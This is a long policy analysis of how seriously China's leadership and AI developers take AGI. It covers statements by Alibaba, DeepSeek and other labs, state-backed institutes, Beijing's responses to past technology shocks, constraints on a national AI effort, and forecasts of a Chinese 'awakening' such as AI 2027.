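### Eddie Wu on superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described the route to superintelligence in more detail than any other head of a large Chinese company. In a September 2025 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full, he called AGI inevitable and laid out three stages. AI first learns from what people have written. It then acts in the world by using tools, the stage he said the industry had reached. Finally, it improves itself by learning directly from the physical world and redesigning its own training. He gave no date for the last stage.

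Wu also had a commercial interest in what he predicted. He said the world might end up with only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms and presented Alibaba as a company that could run one. Alibaba's shares rose. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, the editor who introduced Afra thought Wu seemed sincere but that the market's appetite for AI spending probably explained the speech better. Wu expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26% a year. Computing power would grow faster as chips improve, but a cloud company could make the same plan without expecting an intelligence explosion.

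The speech is better evidence of what Beijing tolerates. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant was then cancelled. Afra says Alibaba and other big technology companies avoided grand visions for years afterwards, so their silence is weak evidence that they did not believe in AGI. By November 2025 Wu felt free to repeat his ideas at the government-backed World Internet Conference, as Zhang (2025) reported. Officials who let an executive talk about superintelligence may see such talk as harmless salesmanship.

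### A 20% chance of leading

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent attended, but DeepSeek did not. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of the discussion.

The developers took AGI seriously but did not agree on what it was. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought that machines' advantages in calculation, programming and search might add up to superintelligence in some areas. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, quoted his company's chatbot, Kimi, as saying that abandoning AGI would mean giving up "the upper bound of human civilization". Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, took a more practical view, saying that what people call AGI is really about solving the rare problems that users can't get help with anywhere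 else.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought AI self-improvement had already begun. He said Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for the Claude project. But he expected the change to be gradual, and named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next major method.

The moderator asked how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was "quite high". Lin said 20%, and called that "already very optimistic". He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation, while his own team used most of its share to serve customers. Tang warned that the real gap might be widening, because American companies keep most of their models closed.

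Lin's estimate is about which company leads, and he did not say that AGI would arrive in the same period. A government that expected AGI by then, and thought the winner would dominate, should find a 20% chance of leading alarming. Neither Lin nor Tang argued for an emergency programme. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang wanted the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and make competition between large and small firms fairer. Liang, in the leaked transcript, complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and spreading resources thin, but he expected the market to reduce them to three or four.

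### How convinced the companies are

Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are more convinced of AGI than most observers realise, and he bases this partly on their own statements. He told Thompson that DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, that Moonshot's goals are AGI and globalisation, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash self-improvement.

Executives use earnings calls to promote their companies to shareholders, so what they say there is weak evidence of what they believe. The companies' actions fit Chorzempa's view better. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian gives the example of MiniMax, a start-up that its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, but it did not mention recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed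 lab, went further, reporting that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented the work in the language of the government's AI+ targets.

Qian concludes that Chinese labs are building some of what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, though the labs don't use that name. She doesn't think they are hiding anything, because automating software work is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. For the same reason, the 80% figure is better evidence of what MiniMax can do than of what its managers expect. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, has said that AGI must handle images and sound as well as text, so he has at least thought about how to build it.

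The case that a developer sincerely believes in AGI is strongest for DeepSeek, whose founder has staked a fortune on it, and weaker for companies that mainly talk about it to investors. Even the believers may not want to race American labs. Chorzempa says the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on making AI safe and secure. A company with that strategy needs American labs to stay ahead, at least for a while.

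### The state-backed institutes

Scientists at state-backed institutes are closer to the government than the founders are, because public money pays for much of their work and officials ask for their advice. Their projects are better evidence of what the state will support.

Song-Chun Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that large language models are a dead end. He compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants AI that sets its own tasks, learns by interacting with its surroundings and acts on values its designers built in. CSET points out that this approach would appeal to Party leaders, since the output of large language models is hard to censor reliably. Officials could therefore fund Zhu because they want obedient AI, whether or not they expect AGI soon.

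In May 2025 CSET described two related projects in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which millions of simulated people interact. The developers hope that AI will grow more intelligent by learning from realistic surroundings, and that the city can use the simulator to test policies.

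CSET sees Wuhan as the first step towards a national rollout of AGI research, but the evidence also supports a more modest reading. Zhu has said the simulator could help to manage large cities and monitor the movement of crowds, which a mayor might want even if AGI never came. The industrial project's main computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 400 H200s, or a fifth of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The centre also hosts a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so this "alternative" route to AGI still relies partly on large models.

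The central government also provides some support. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included simulations of this kind in its guide to grants for AGI research. This shows that the state funds work on AGI under that name. But it can fund such research without expecting results within a few years, as it does with fusion.

CSET claims more broadly that influential Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can produce general AI. For a study published in January 2025, CSET gathered public statements by leading scientists and government bodies, then searched for papers on both general AI and language models, published since 2021 and mainly by Chinese authors, and found 78. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a specialist reviewed the other 63 and picked out 24 that dealt with weaknesses of language models.

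This method can show that prominent doubters exist, but not how common they are. The specialist was looking for papers about weaknesses, and CSET had no matching sample of American papers to compare them with. Some of the 24 papers look like ordinary attempts to improve language models, such as one on more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks. CSET also quotes Tang Jie, although he founded a company that sells language models. He thinks these models will keep improving as they grow but may not be enough by themselves, which many Americans also believe.

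Some of the criticism is also out of date. Zhu argued that large models lacked mathematical reasoning, but in September 2025 Wu told his audience that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What a count of language models leaves out

An observer who counts only language models would miss Zhu's institute, the social simulator and much of China's robotics research. Qian explains how robotics could be part of a route to AGI. A model first learns to handle language, images and sound. It then learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and tests those actions through a robot body. The results go back into training, and the cycle repeats. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described such a loop, although shortly before his company's stock-market listing. Some local governments already pay for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots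 practise everyday tasks and collect data.

This loop would be much slower than one in which software rewrites software, because robots have to move real objects in real time. Someone who expects AGI to come this way has less reason to panic about an American lead in chips and more reason to spend on factories and robots.

Qian suspects that the idea of reaching AGI through physical experience appeals in China partly because it suits the country's strengths. China's shortage of computing power is a crippling disadvantage if automated coding leads to AGI. But if physical experience matters more, its factories become an advantage and its chipmakers have time to catch up. She thinks Americans, with their plentiful chips, are just as inclined to favour a theory that suits them.

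The chip shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because the theory is older. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was studying embodied AI in the 1980s, and CSET found that Beijing scientists proposed it as a route to AGI in 2021, the year before the main American chip controls. The shortage may have helped the theory win more support, but it doesn't affect every developer the same way. DeepSeek is short of chips, yet Liang said in the leaked meeting that models of the physical world were irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence. He expects AI to improve itself first and then solve robotics, the reverse of the order Qian describes.

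Counting only language models leaves out part of China's effort, but counting every robot would be a worse mistake, because China also wants robots to make up for its shrinking workforce. It would help to find out how a robot's data is used. If a factory uses the data only to make the same robot better at welding, the project is industrial automation. If developers collect data from many kinds of robots to train one general model, a link to AGI is more plausible, though they may only want a better product. American companies such as Google DeepMind also build models of the physical world, so any comparison should include this research on both sides.

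### How developers' beliefs could reach Xi

Liang had access to both of China's top leaders in early 2025. On 20 January he spoke at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the government's draft annual work report, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so officials must have invited him before the model drew attention abroad. In February he attended Xi's symposium with business leaders. State television showed him briefly, but The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) notes that the official account of the meeting did not quote him. What he told either leader about AGI, if anything, is not public.

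The policies that followed do not suggest that Liang persuaded the government to adopt his goal. The Politburo's study session in April stressed applications, the State Council's AI+ guidance in August set targets for adoption, and the work report of March 2026 left out general AI. Meeting Xi did not give DeepSeek priority for Chinese chips either. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked meeting, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang said that those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Still, a government that had adopted his goal would probably have made sure that his lab got the chips first.

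Contacts between officials and AI companies in 2026 were more practical. Officials told leading labs how many H200s they might buy, and discussed export limits on models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In these talks, companies could explain what they needed and officials could set conditions without the two sides having to agree about AGI.

Academics may have better access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. By Qian's account, he expects AGI to not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens. If he explained this to Xi, the leadership may associate AGI with capable robots that improve slowly through experience. Xi could then believe in AGI and still see no reason to hurry to build data centres.

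Qian also finds scientists' ideas in the five-year plan. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua spoke in 2025 about the collective intelligence of groups of agents, and the plan promotes "swarm intelligence" (群体智能). In 2024, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed combining general and specialist models, and the plan supports both kinds. These matches are suggestive at best, because "swarm intelligence" was already in the government's 2017 plan and almost any AI policy would support both kinds of model.

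A closer match to the five-year plan's wording comes from Wu Zhaohui, who served as a vice minister of science. In March 2024 he said that China must "explore the development of GAI [general AI] in multiple ways" (多路径地探索通用人工智能发展), in CSET's translation. Two years later the plan called for exploring development paths for general AI in nearly the same words. Wu had been president of Zhejiang University and later became vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Officials like him, who move between research and government, could carry an idea from a laboratory into a national plan. But labs also borrow from the government. Qian describes state-backed labs stretching the AI+ programme to justify research on AGI, so similar wording alone cannot show who persuaded whom.

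Leaders also hear from people with other priorities. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China should concentrate on using AI to solve practical problems of development. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than pursuing AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

Owning shares gives the state another way to learn what developers believe. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that the state's semiconductor fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round. The national AI fund joined instead, with much less money than TechCentral.ie says the state had first intended. It is not clear whether Liang limited the state's share or the fund's managers lost interest. Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* reports that every outside investor except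 the national fund had to accept a five-year lock-up and give up voting rights. The fund's special terms may give it better access to information, but its stake is too small to outvote Liang. Even before it bought shares, the government could put pressure on him, for example through its control over chip imports and his employees' travel.

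## What pushes Beijing to do more and what holds it back

Liang Wenfeng met both of China's top leaders in early 2025 without visibly changing their goals. Outside events have influenced Beijing more than founders or scientists have. Four shocks since 2016 show how quickly it reacts to AI news and what it tends to do.

### Four shocks

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, China's Ke Jie, and two months later the State Council issued its AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Washington in 1957.

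AlphaGo cannot have been the only cause. Chinese ministries published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, so soon after the first match that they had probably begun it before the match. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) links the 2017 plan to an economic strategy that was already under way. Officials could pay for the plan through government venture funds, which had existed since 2005. They were creating an average of 238 new funds a year, and the plan directed this system towards AI. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The plan appeared only in July 2017, so some investors must have moved before it.

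The next shock was the American chip controls of October 2022, which seemed at the time to threaten the survival of Chinese AI. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization that December, barred the American firm Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure in May 2023, and announced controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, that July. The largest sum of money came in May 2024, when the third semiconductor fund opened. Singer and Sheehan think the controls had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the protection that Huawei and other chipmakers now receive, including tax breaks, procurement mandates and informal pressure on state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia.

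OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Beijing's first formal response came in April 2023, when the internet regulator drafted rules requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. The Politburo endorsed general AI later that month. Scholars held roundtables and published criticisms of the draft, Baidu quietly lobbied against it, and in July the regulator issued softer rules. The leadership also put off a comprehensive AI law. Companies gained more freedom to build chatbots, but no large new source of money. Youth unemployment had reached 21.3% in June, so officials had good reason to ease pressure on business even without ChatGPT.

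The fastest reaction followed a Chinese success, DeepSeek's R1. Liang attended Xi's symposium within a month, the Politburo studied AI within about three months, and the AI+ guidance followed in August 2025. The national AI fund and the Bank of China's programme date from the same month as R1, so officials must have planned them beforehand. R1's success also brought supervision, with authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and telling headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports.

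| Shock | First response | Larger response | What the state mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Ministries' three-year plan, 2 months | State Council plan, 16 months | Directed existing funds and local governments towards AI |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Trade complaint, 2 months | Third semiconductor fund, 19 months | Paid for and protected Chinese chipmaking |
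| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Strict draft rules, 4 months | Softer final rules, 8 months | Gave companies more room |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Xi's symposium, 4 weeks | AI+ guidance, 7 months | Promoted adoption and watched DeepSeek more closely |

After a shock, Beijing can hold meetings within weeks and rewrite rules within months, but it has taken more than a year to raise large sums. None of the four shocks led to a national project to train a frontier model. The chip controls drew the most expensive response, probably because a foreign government had cut off something specific that Chinese engineers could try to make. But four cases are a small sample, and all of them are well known because Beijing responded. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came out in 2020 and prompted no comparable change in Chinese policy.

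### Confidence and growth

Singer and Sheehan, both of the Carnegie Endowment, offer a model that would explain why Beijing reacted to ChatGPT and not to GPT-3. They argue that Chinese AI policy depends on the state of the economy and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. In their model, leaders loosen the rules and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and they reassert control when they feel strong.

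From 2020 to late 2022, Beijing had reason to feel strong. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In late 2022, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind in AI, and economic growth for the year dropped to 3.1%. In the Carnegie model, the AI gap and the weaker economy both pushed Beijing to relax its control over AI companies.

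After R1, confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy stayed weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan do not claim to know which of the two factors will influence Beijing more. They expect Beijing to become harder to predict, and to tighten control if the economy improves.

They call this the first time since 2017 that the two factors have moved in opposite directions. But their own account of 2017 to 2020 describes a similar mismatch, because China's leaders thought they were behind while the economy grew by about 6.5% a year. Beijing chose investment and light regulation then. If low confidence outweighed a healthy economy in those years, high confidence might outweigh a weak economy now, which would mean more control.

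Since mid-2025 Beijing has pursued both growth and control. It set high targets for AI adoption at home, while reversing the sale of Manus and drafting limits on exports of AI technology. Controls at the border slow domestic growth relatively little, so they partly ease the conflict between the two goals. But Beijing has also imposed new rules on companies at home, such as requiring labels for AI-generated content.

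The model explains regulation better than investment, and neither of its factors is a belief about AGI. If American labs pulled clearly ahead while the Chinese economy stayed weak, the model would predict a response similar to that of 2023, with lighter rules and more help for companies. Those two factors alone would not lead it to predict a crash programme to build AGI, which would need some further cause.

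### What might move Beijing now

China's clearest response in 2026 has been to American models with strong hacking ability. In June, *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) described security firms and elite state universities building AI agents and training specialists to counter Anthropic's Mythos. They were improving their ability to attack as well as defend. In July, Beijing warned of security risks in older versions of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the tool.

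*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August officials privately feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon. A month later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named the model in public. Its abilities worried him even though, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not accuse anyone of having used it against China.

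Mythos resembles the chip controls in that a rival has something specific that could hurt China, and several ministries know what to do about it. So far they have treated it as a network security problem. That could change if officials concluded that only an equally capable Chinese model could find the flaws first. The security services would then have a reason to demand a frontier model, and they could make the case to Xi without mentioning AGI.

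In China, it is mainly companies that have responded to AI that does AI research. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The official journal *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion in November, but no public report has linked a new state programme to American labs' progress. Much of that progress happens inside the labs, where Chinese officials cannot easily judge it.

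Even if Chinese leaders were persuaded to do more, they might not respond as Americans expect. Qian predicts that when Beijing decides to race, it will not rush to build the "software machine god" that American labs have in mind. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models, which learn how physical surroundings change, would emerge in 2026 as the main path to AGI. If China's leaders acted on that prediction, they might put emergency money into robots and simulations, and observers watching only for giant chip clusters could miss the change.

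A wider American lead has not clearly pushed Beijing to do more. VandeHei puts the gap at about half a year, though every major release changes the estimates. Beijing's decision to keep most H200 chips out suggests it can tolerate a gap of that size. ChatGPT alarmed China partly because anyone who tried it could see how good it was. Scores on technical tests are easier to explain away, so to cause similar alarm, a growing lead would probably have to show up in something officials already track, such as lost export orders or a hacked power company.

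Military use has increased demand for AI without producing a visible race. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that Chinese military researchers had used Anthropic's model to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target. This is evidence of what the researchers want, and perhaps of the limits of the Chinese models available to them, but it does not show that their superiors have adopted a new policy. China's public statements on military AI have mostly been about caution and human control.

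A war could have a much larger effect. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 shocked the Chinese military, and in 1993 the leadership adopted a new strategy of preparing for high-technology wars. If AI gave the United States an equally obvious victory, Chinese generals would have reason to ask for more AI even if they did not expect superintelligence.

American mobilisation has already led Beijing to consider similar measures. In June, TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Washington had put export controls on Mythos partly because a group linked to China might have gained access to it. The following month, Beijing began to consider limits on China's own best models. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) describes these limits as mirroring the American crackdown.

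Chinese officials react more readily to American plans to contain China than to American warnings about AI. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports that these statements drew no official Chinese response. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei combined a similar proposal with calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Within days, China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community told Zhuang and Sheehan that they were increasingly concerned about the risks of frontier models and interested in a slowdown as one response.

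*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Washington has not publicly started a real Manhattan Project for AI, so we don't know how Beijing would respond to one. The chip controls suggest that Beijing would take it far more seriously than another impressive model.

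### What holds Beijing back

China's provinces supply much of the money for AI, and many of them are deep in debt. By 2022 some local governments could not pay salaries. Singer and Sheehan say it would make no economic sense for each province to train its own frontier model, but open models let local governments build applications at a fraction of the cost. Debt therefore pushes provinces towards adopting existing models. It restrains the central government less, because Beijing can borrow more easily.

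Xi has also complained about provinces copying one another. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, he asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. His complaint is consistent with wanting to win an AI race, because chips spread among dozens of local projects are hard to use together. The following month's AI+ guidance made restraint harder by giving every province a reason to invest. The programme covers six broad areas by the Carnegie Endowment's count, from scientific research to government, so almost any local project could qualify.

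High youth unemployment gives Beijing a reason to promote AI and a reason to be wary of it. The rate was 19% in September 2026, about twice the American rate, which makes any new source of growth attractive. In 2023, when the rate was even higher, Beijing loosened its rules for AI companies. But officials now have more reason to see AI as a cause of unemployment. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of AI replacing workers has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Party is also increasingly worried about the public's anxiety.

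Fear of job losses could hold Beijing back more as belief in AGI grows. An official who expects modest improvements in factory software can hope that displaced workers will find other jobs, but one who expects machines to do nearly all mental work has to plan for far more unemployment. That would be a serious problem for the Party, which bases much of its legitimacy on rising incomes. Such an official might want China to build AGI first but delay its use.

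Party control slows companies in more direct ways. Officials screen DeepSeek's investors and restrict its employees' travel, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and learn from foreign colleagues. Censorship, however, seems to have become less of an obstacle. The internet regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may worry less about chatbots than about social media, where a forbidden post can reach millions of people instead of a single user.

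Doubts about the technology's payoff are harder to measure. In a September 2025 essay, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks to government officials, compared the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality. He thought AI might approach a "singularity", the point at which it surpasses human abilities, but never reach it. He expected the American AI bubble to burst between 2026 and 2030 and advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

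Some of Di's evidence is out of date. He cited firms where AI-written code had made programmers less efficient, but by January 2026 Tencent's Yao Shunyu was saying that Claude had written nearly all the code for its own project. Di also wants the state to do more, and recommends subsidies, cheap finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI through developing countries, at a loss if necessary. Leaders who shared his doubts could spend heavily on AI without funding any large training runs.

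Xi could overcome several of these constraints, though not the shortage of good chips, if he became convinced that AGI was near and that coming second would be disastrous. He could order companies to pool their chips without borrowing much, accept job losses for the sake of security, and use the project to tighten the Party's control over the labs. Doubt about the payoff is therefore the most important political constraint, because the others would matter less without it.

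### How a whole-nation effort would work

China's model for such an effort is the programme it calls "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星). The leadership decided in 1955 to build nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union provided training and technology until relations broke down at the end of the decade. In November 1962 the Party set up a special committee led by Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice premiers and seven senior officials. The committee could order ministries, provinces and the armed forces to hand over people, materials and factory time. Organisers drew on 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, then launched a satellite in April 1970.

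An AI version could start with the Party's science and technology commission. The Standing Committee would need to give it a defined goal and authority over ministries that usually compete with each other. The commission could then choose one or two labs, assign them the best imported and domestic chips, and reserve large sites with enough electricity. It would also have to decide which researchers to transfer and which papers to keep secret. Much of this could happen faster than in the 1960s, because the chips, data centres and research teams already exist.

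The old method would work less well for AI than it did for the bomb. After Hiroshima, Chinese physicists knew that a bomb would work, and officials could judge success by whether it exploded. Nobody has yet built AGI, Chinese scientists disagree about how to do it, and experts could argue for years about whether a given system qualifies. A committee that picked the wrong technical approach might waste most of the country's best chips on it.

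China's leading AI researchers work for companies that earn money from their models, improve them with users' feedback and compete for staff, whereas its nuclear scientists in the 1960s worked for the state and had no customers. Haiqing Yu sums up the present arrangement with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". A state takeover would bring scattered chips together but could destroy some of the competition that produced DeepSeek and Moonshot.

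Even if China succeeded in AI, it would gain a different kind of security from the kind nuclear weapons provide. A few reliable nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger rival for decades, so they are valuable even to the second or fifth country to build them. An AI model can lose its lead within months, so China would have to keep paying for new chips and training runs unless the first AGI could keep itself ahead, as the disputed American assumption holds.

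The comparison with China's nuclear programme partly supports the expectation that Beijing will respond strongly to American pressure. When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, Chinese leaders kept the programme going through a famine and put more effort into doing without foreign help, as Beijing has done with chips since 2022.

### Two forecasts of an awakening

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting AGI by around 2027. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still a serious contender in the race to build it. He expected Beijing to wake up to the stakes within a few years and commit enormous resources to winning.

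*How did Leopold do?*, a 2026 review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, counts the Chinese awakening among those he got right, along with his forecasts on Chinese chips, power supply and espionage. Whether he was right about an awakening depends on which of the four claims he meant. China's leaders do treat AI as more important than they did in 2024. But he expected a vast Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first, and Beijing has not publicly started one. He predicted this "within a few years", so it could still come true.

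Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* asked whether Aschenbrenner's call for an American race might provoke a Chinese one. Beijing's reaction to Amodei gives this worry some support. Officials had ignored general calls for caution, but they responded within days when Amodei, an American executive, wrote about preserving a lead over China. However, they responded with a public rebuke and no known increase in spending.

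*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, China wakes up to AI in mid-2026. According to Knowt's study notes on *AI 2027*, the Party then nationalises AI research, brings the labs together in a group led by the fictional company DeepCent, pools half the country's computing power and builds a central development zone. Its leaders debate whether to steal the best American model at once or wait for a better one.

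By December 2026, little of this had happened. Chinese labs still competed with one another, and companies kept their own data centres. The draft plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centres is the nearest equivalent to the development zone, but it would spread computing power around the country. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos somewhat resembles the scenario's espionage, but using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights. Weights are the trained parameters that would let China run the model independently.

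*AI 2027*'s mid-2026 date for China's awakening has some leeway. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary on Astral Codex Ten, has China waking up in early 2027, around the same time as the US government. AI progress has also been slower than expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts progress on measurable trends at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Mid-2026 was about 15 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, those 15 months would take 23, which would move the awakening to about March 2027.

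That date is only a rough guide. The 65% measures technical progress through 2025, and political decisions do not follow technical progress at a fixed rate. If nothing like a central project has appeared by the end of 2027, slower technical progress will no longer be enough to explain its absence, and the prediction of how Beijing reacts will probably have been wrong.

### The cost of starting late

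Dean Ball told 80,000 Hours that he feared what China might do if it came to believe in AGI late and felt far behind. A late start could be dangerous as well as expensive. Suppose a government wants 4 million AI chips by the end of 2030. If it starts in January 2027, it needs 1 million a year. If it waits until January 2029, it needs 2 million a year. If its factories can make only 1.5 million a year, it will end up 1 million short, however much it spends.

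A government in that position might look for other ways to close the gap, such as stealing a rival's models, sabotaging its data centres or threatening Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. These options would look more attractive if its leaders believed that losing meant permanent subordination. Ball therefore objects when American officials say that winning the AI race would secure lasting American dominance. He doubts that it would, and thinks the claim could be dangerous if AI improved very quickly.

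A fast follower would question the example's assumption that a chip bought in 2029 does no more work than one bought in 2027. If the later chip did twice as much, the late starter could match the early starter with only 2 million chips, or 1 million a year, and would not need to rush. The late starter would also know which training methods had failed. Chorzempa told Thompson that the Chinese labs hope to borrow American work on safety, which could spare them some of the hardest research. China's nuclear programme offers some support for waiting, since China first tested a bomb 19 years after the United States and still gained a deterrent.

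The strategy requires access to better chips and to the leader's ideas. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, when it expects AI to be transformative. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and the United States keeps its advantage; in the other, Washington doesn't act and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends, but its argument implies that China can follow quickly only while it has this access. The American controls on Mythos are an early attempt to cut off part of it.

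If the routes close, Beijing may not notice right away, because American companies could keep their best models for their own research. China's leaders might then learn about the real gap suddenly, from a cyberattack or a leak, and have little time to decide what to do. This is close to the situation Ball fears, and a patient strategy could lead to it as easily as inattention could.

Ball proposed that the two governments start exchanging information about AI capabilities and how they test them. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could serve that purpose. But if the US told Beijing it had a large lead, that might reassure Beijing that nobody was hiding anything, or it might finally shock Beijing into racing.
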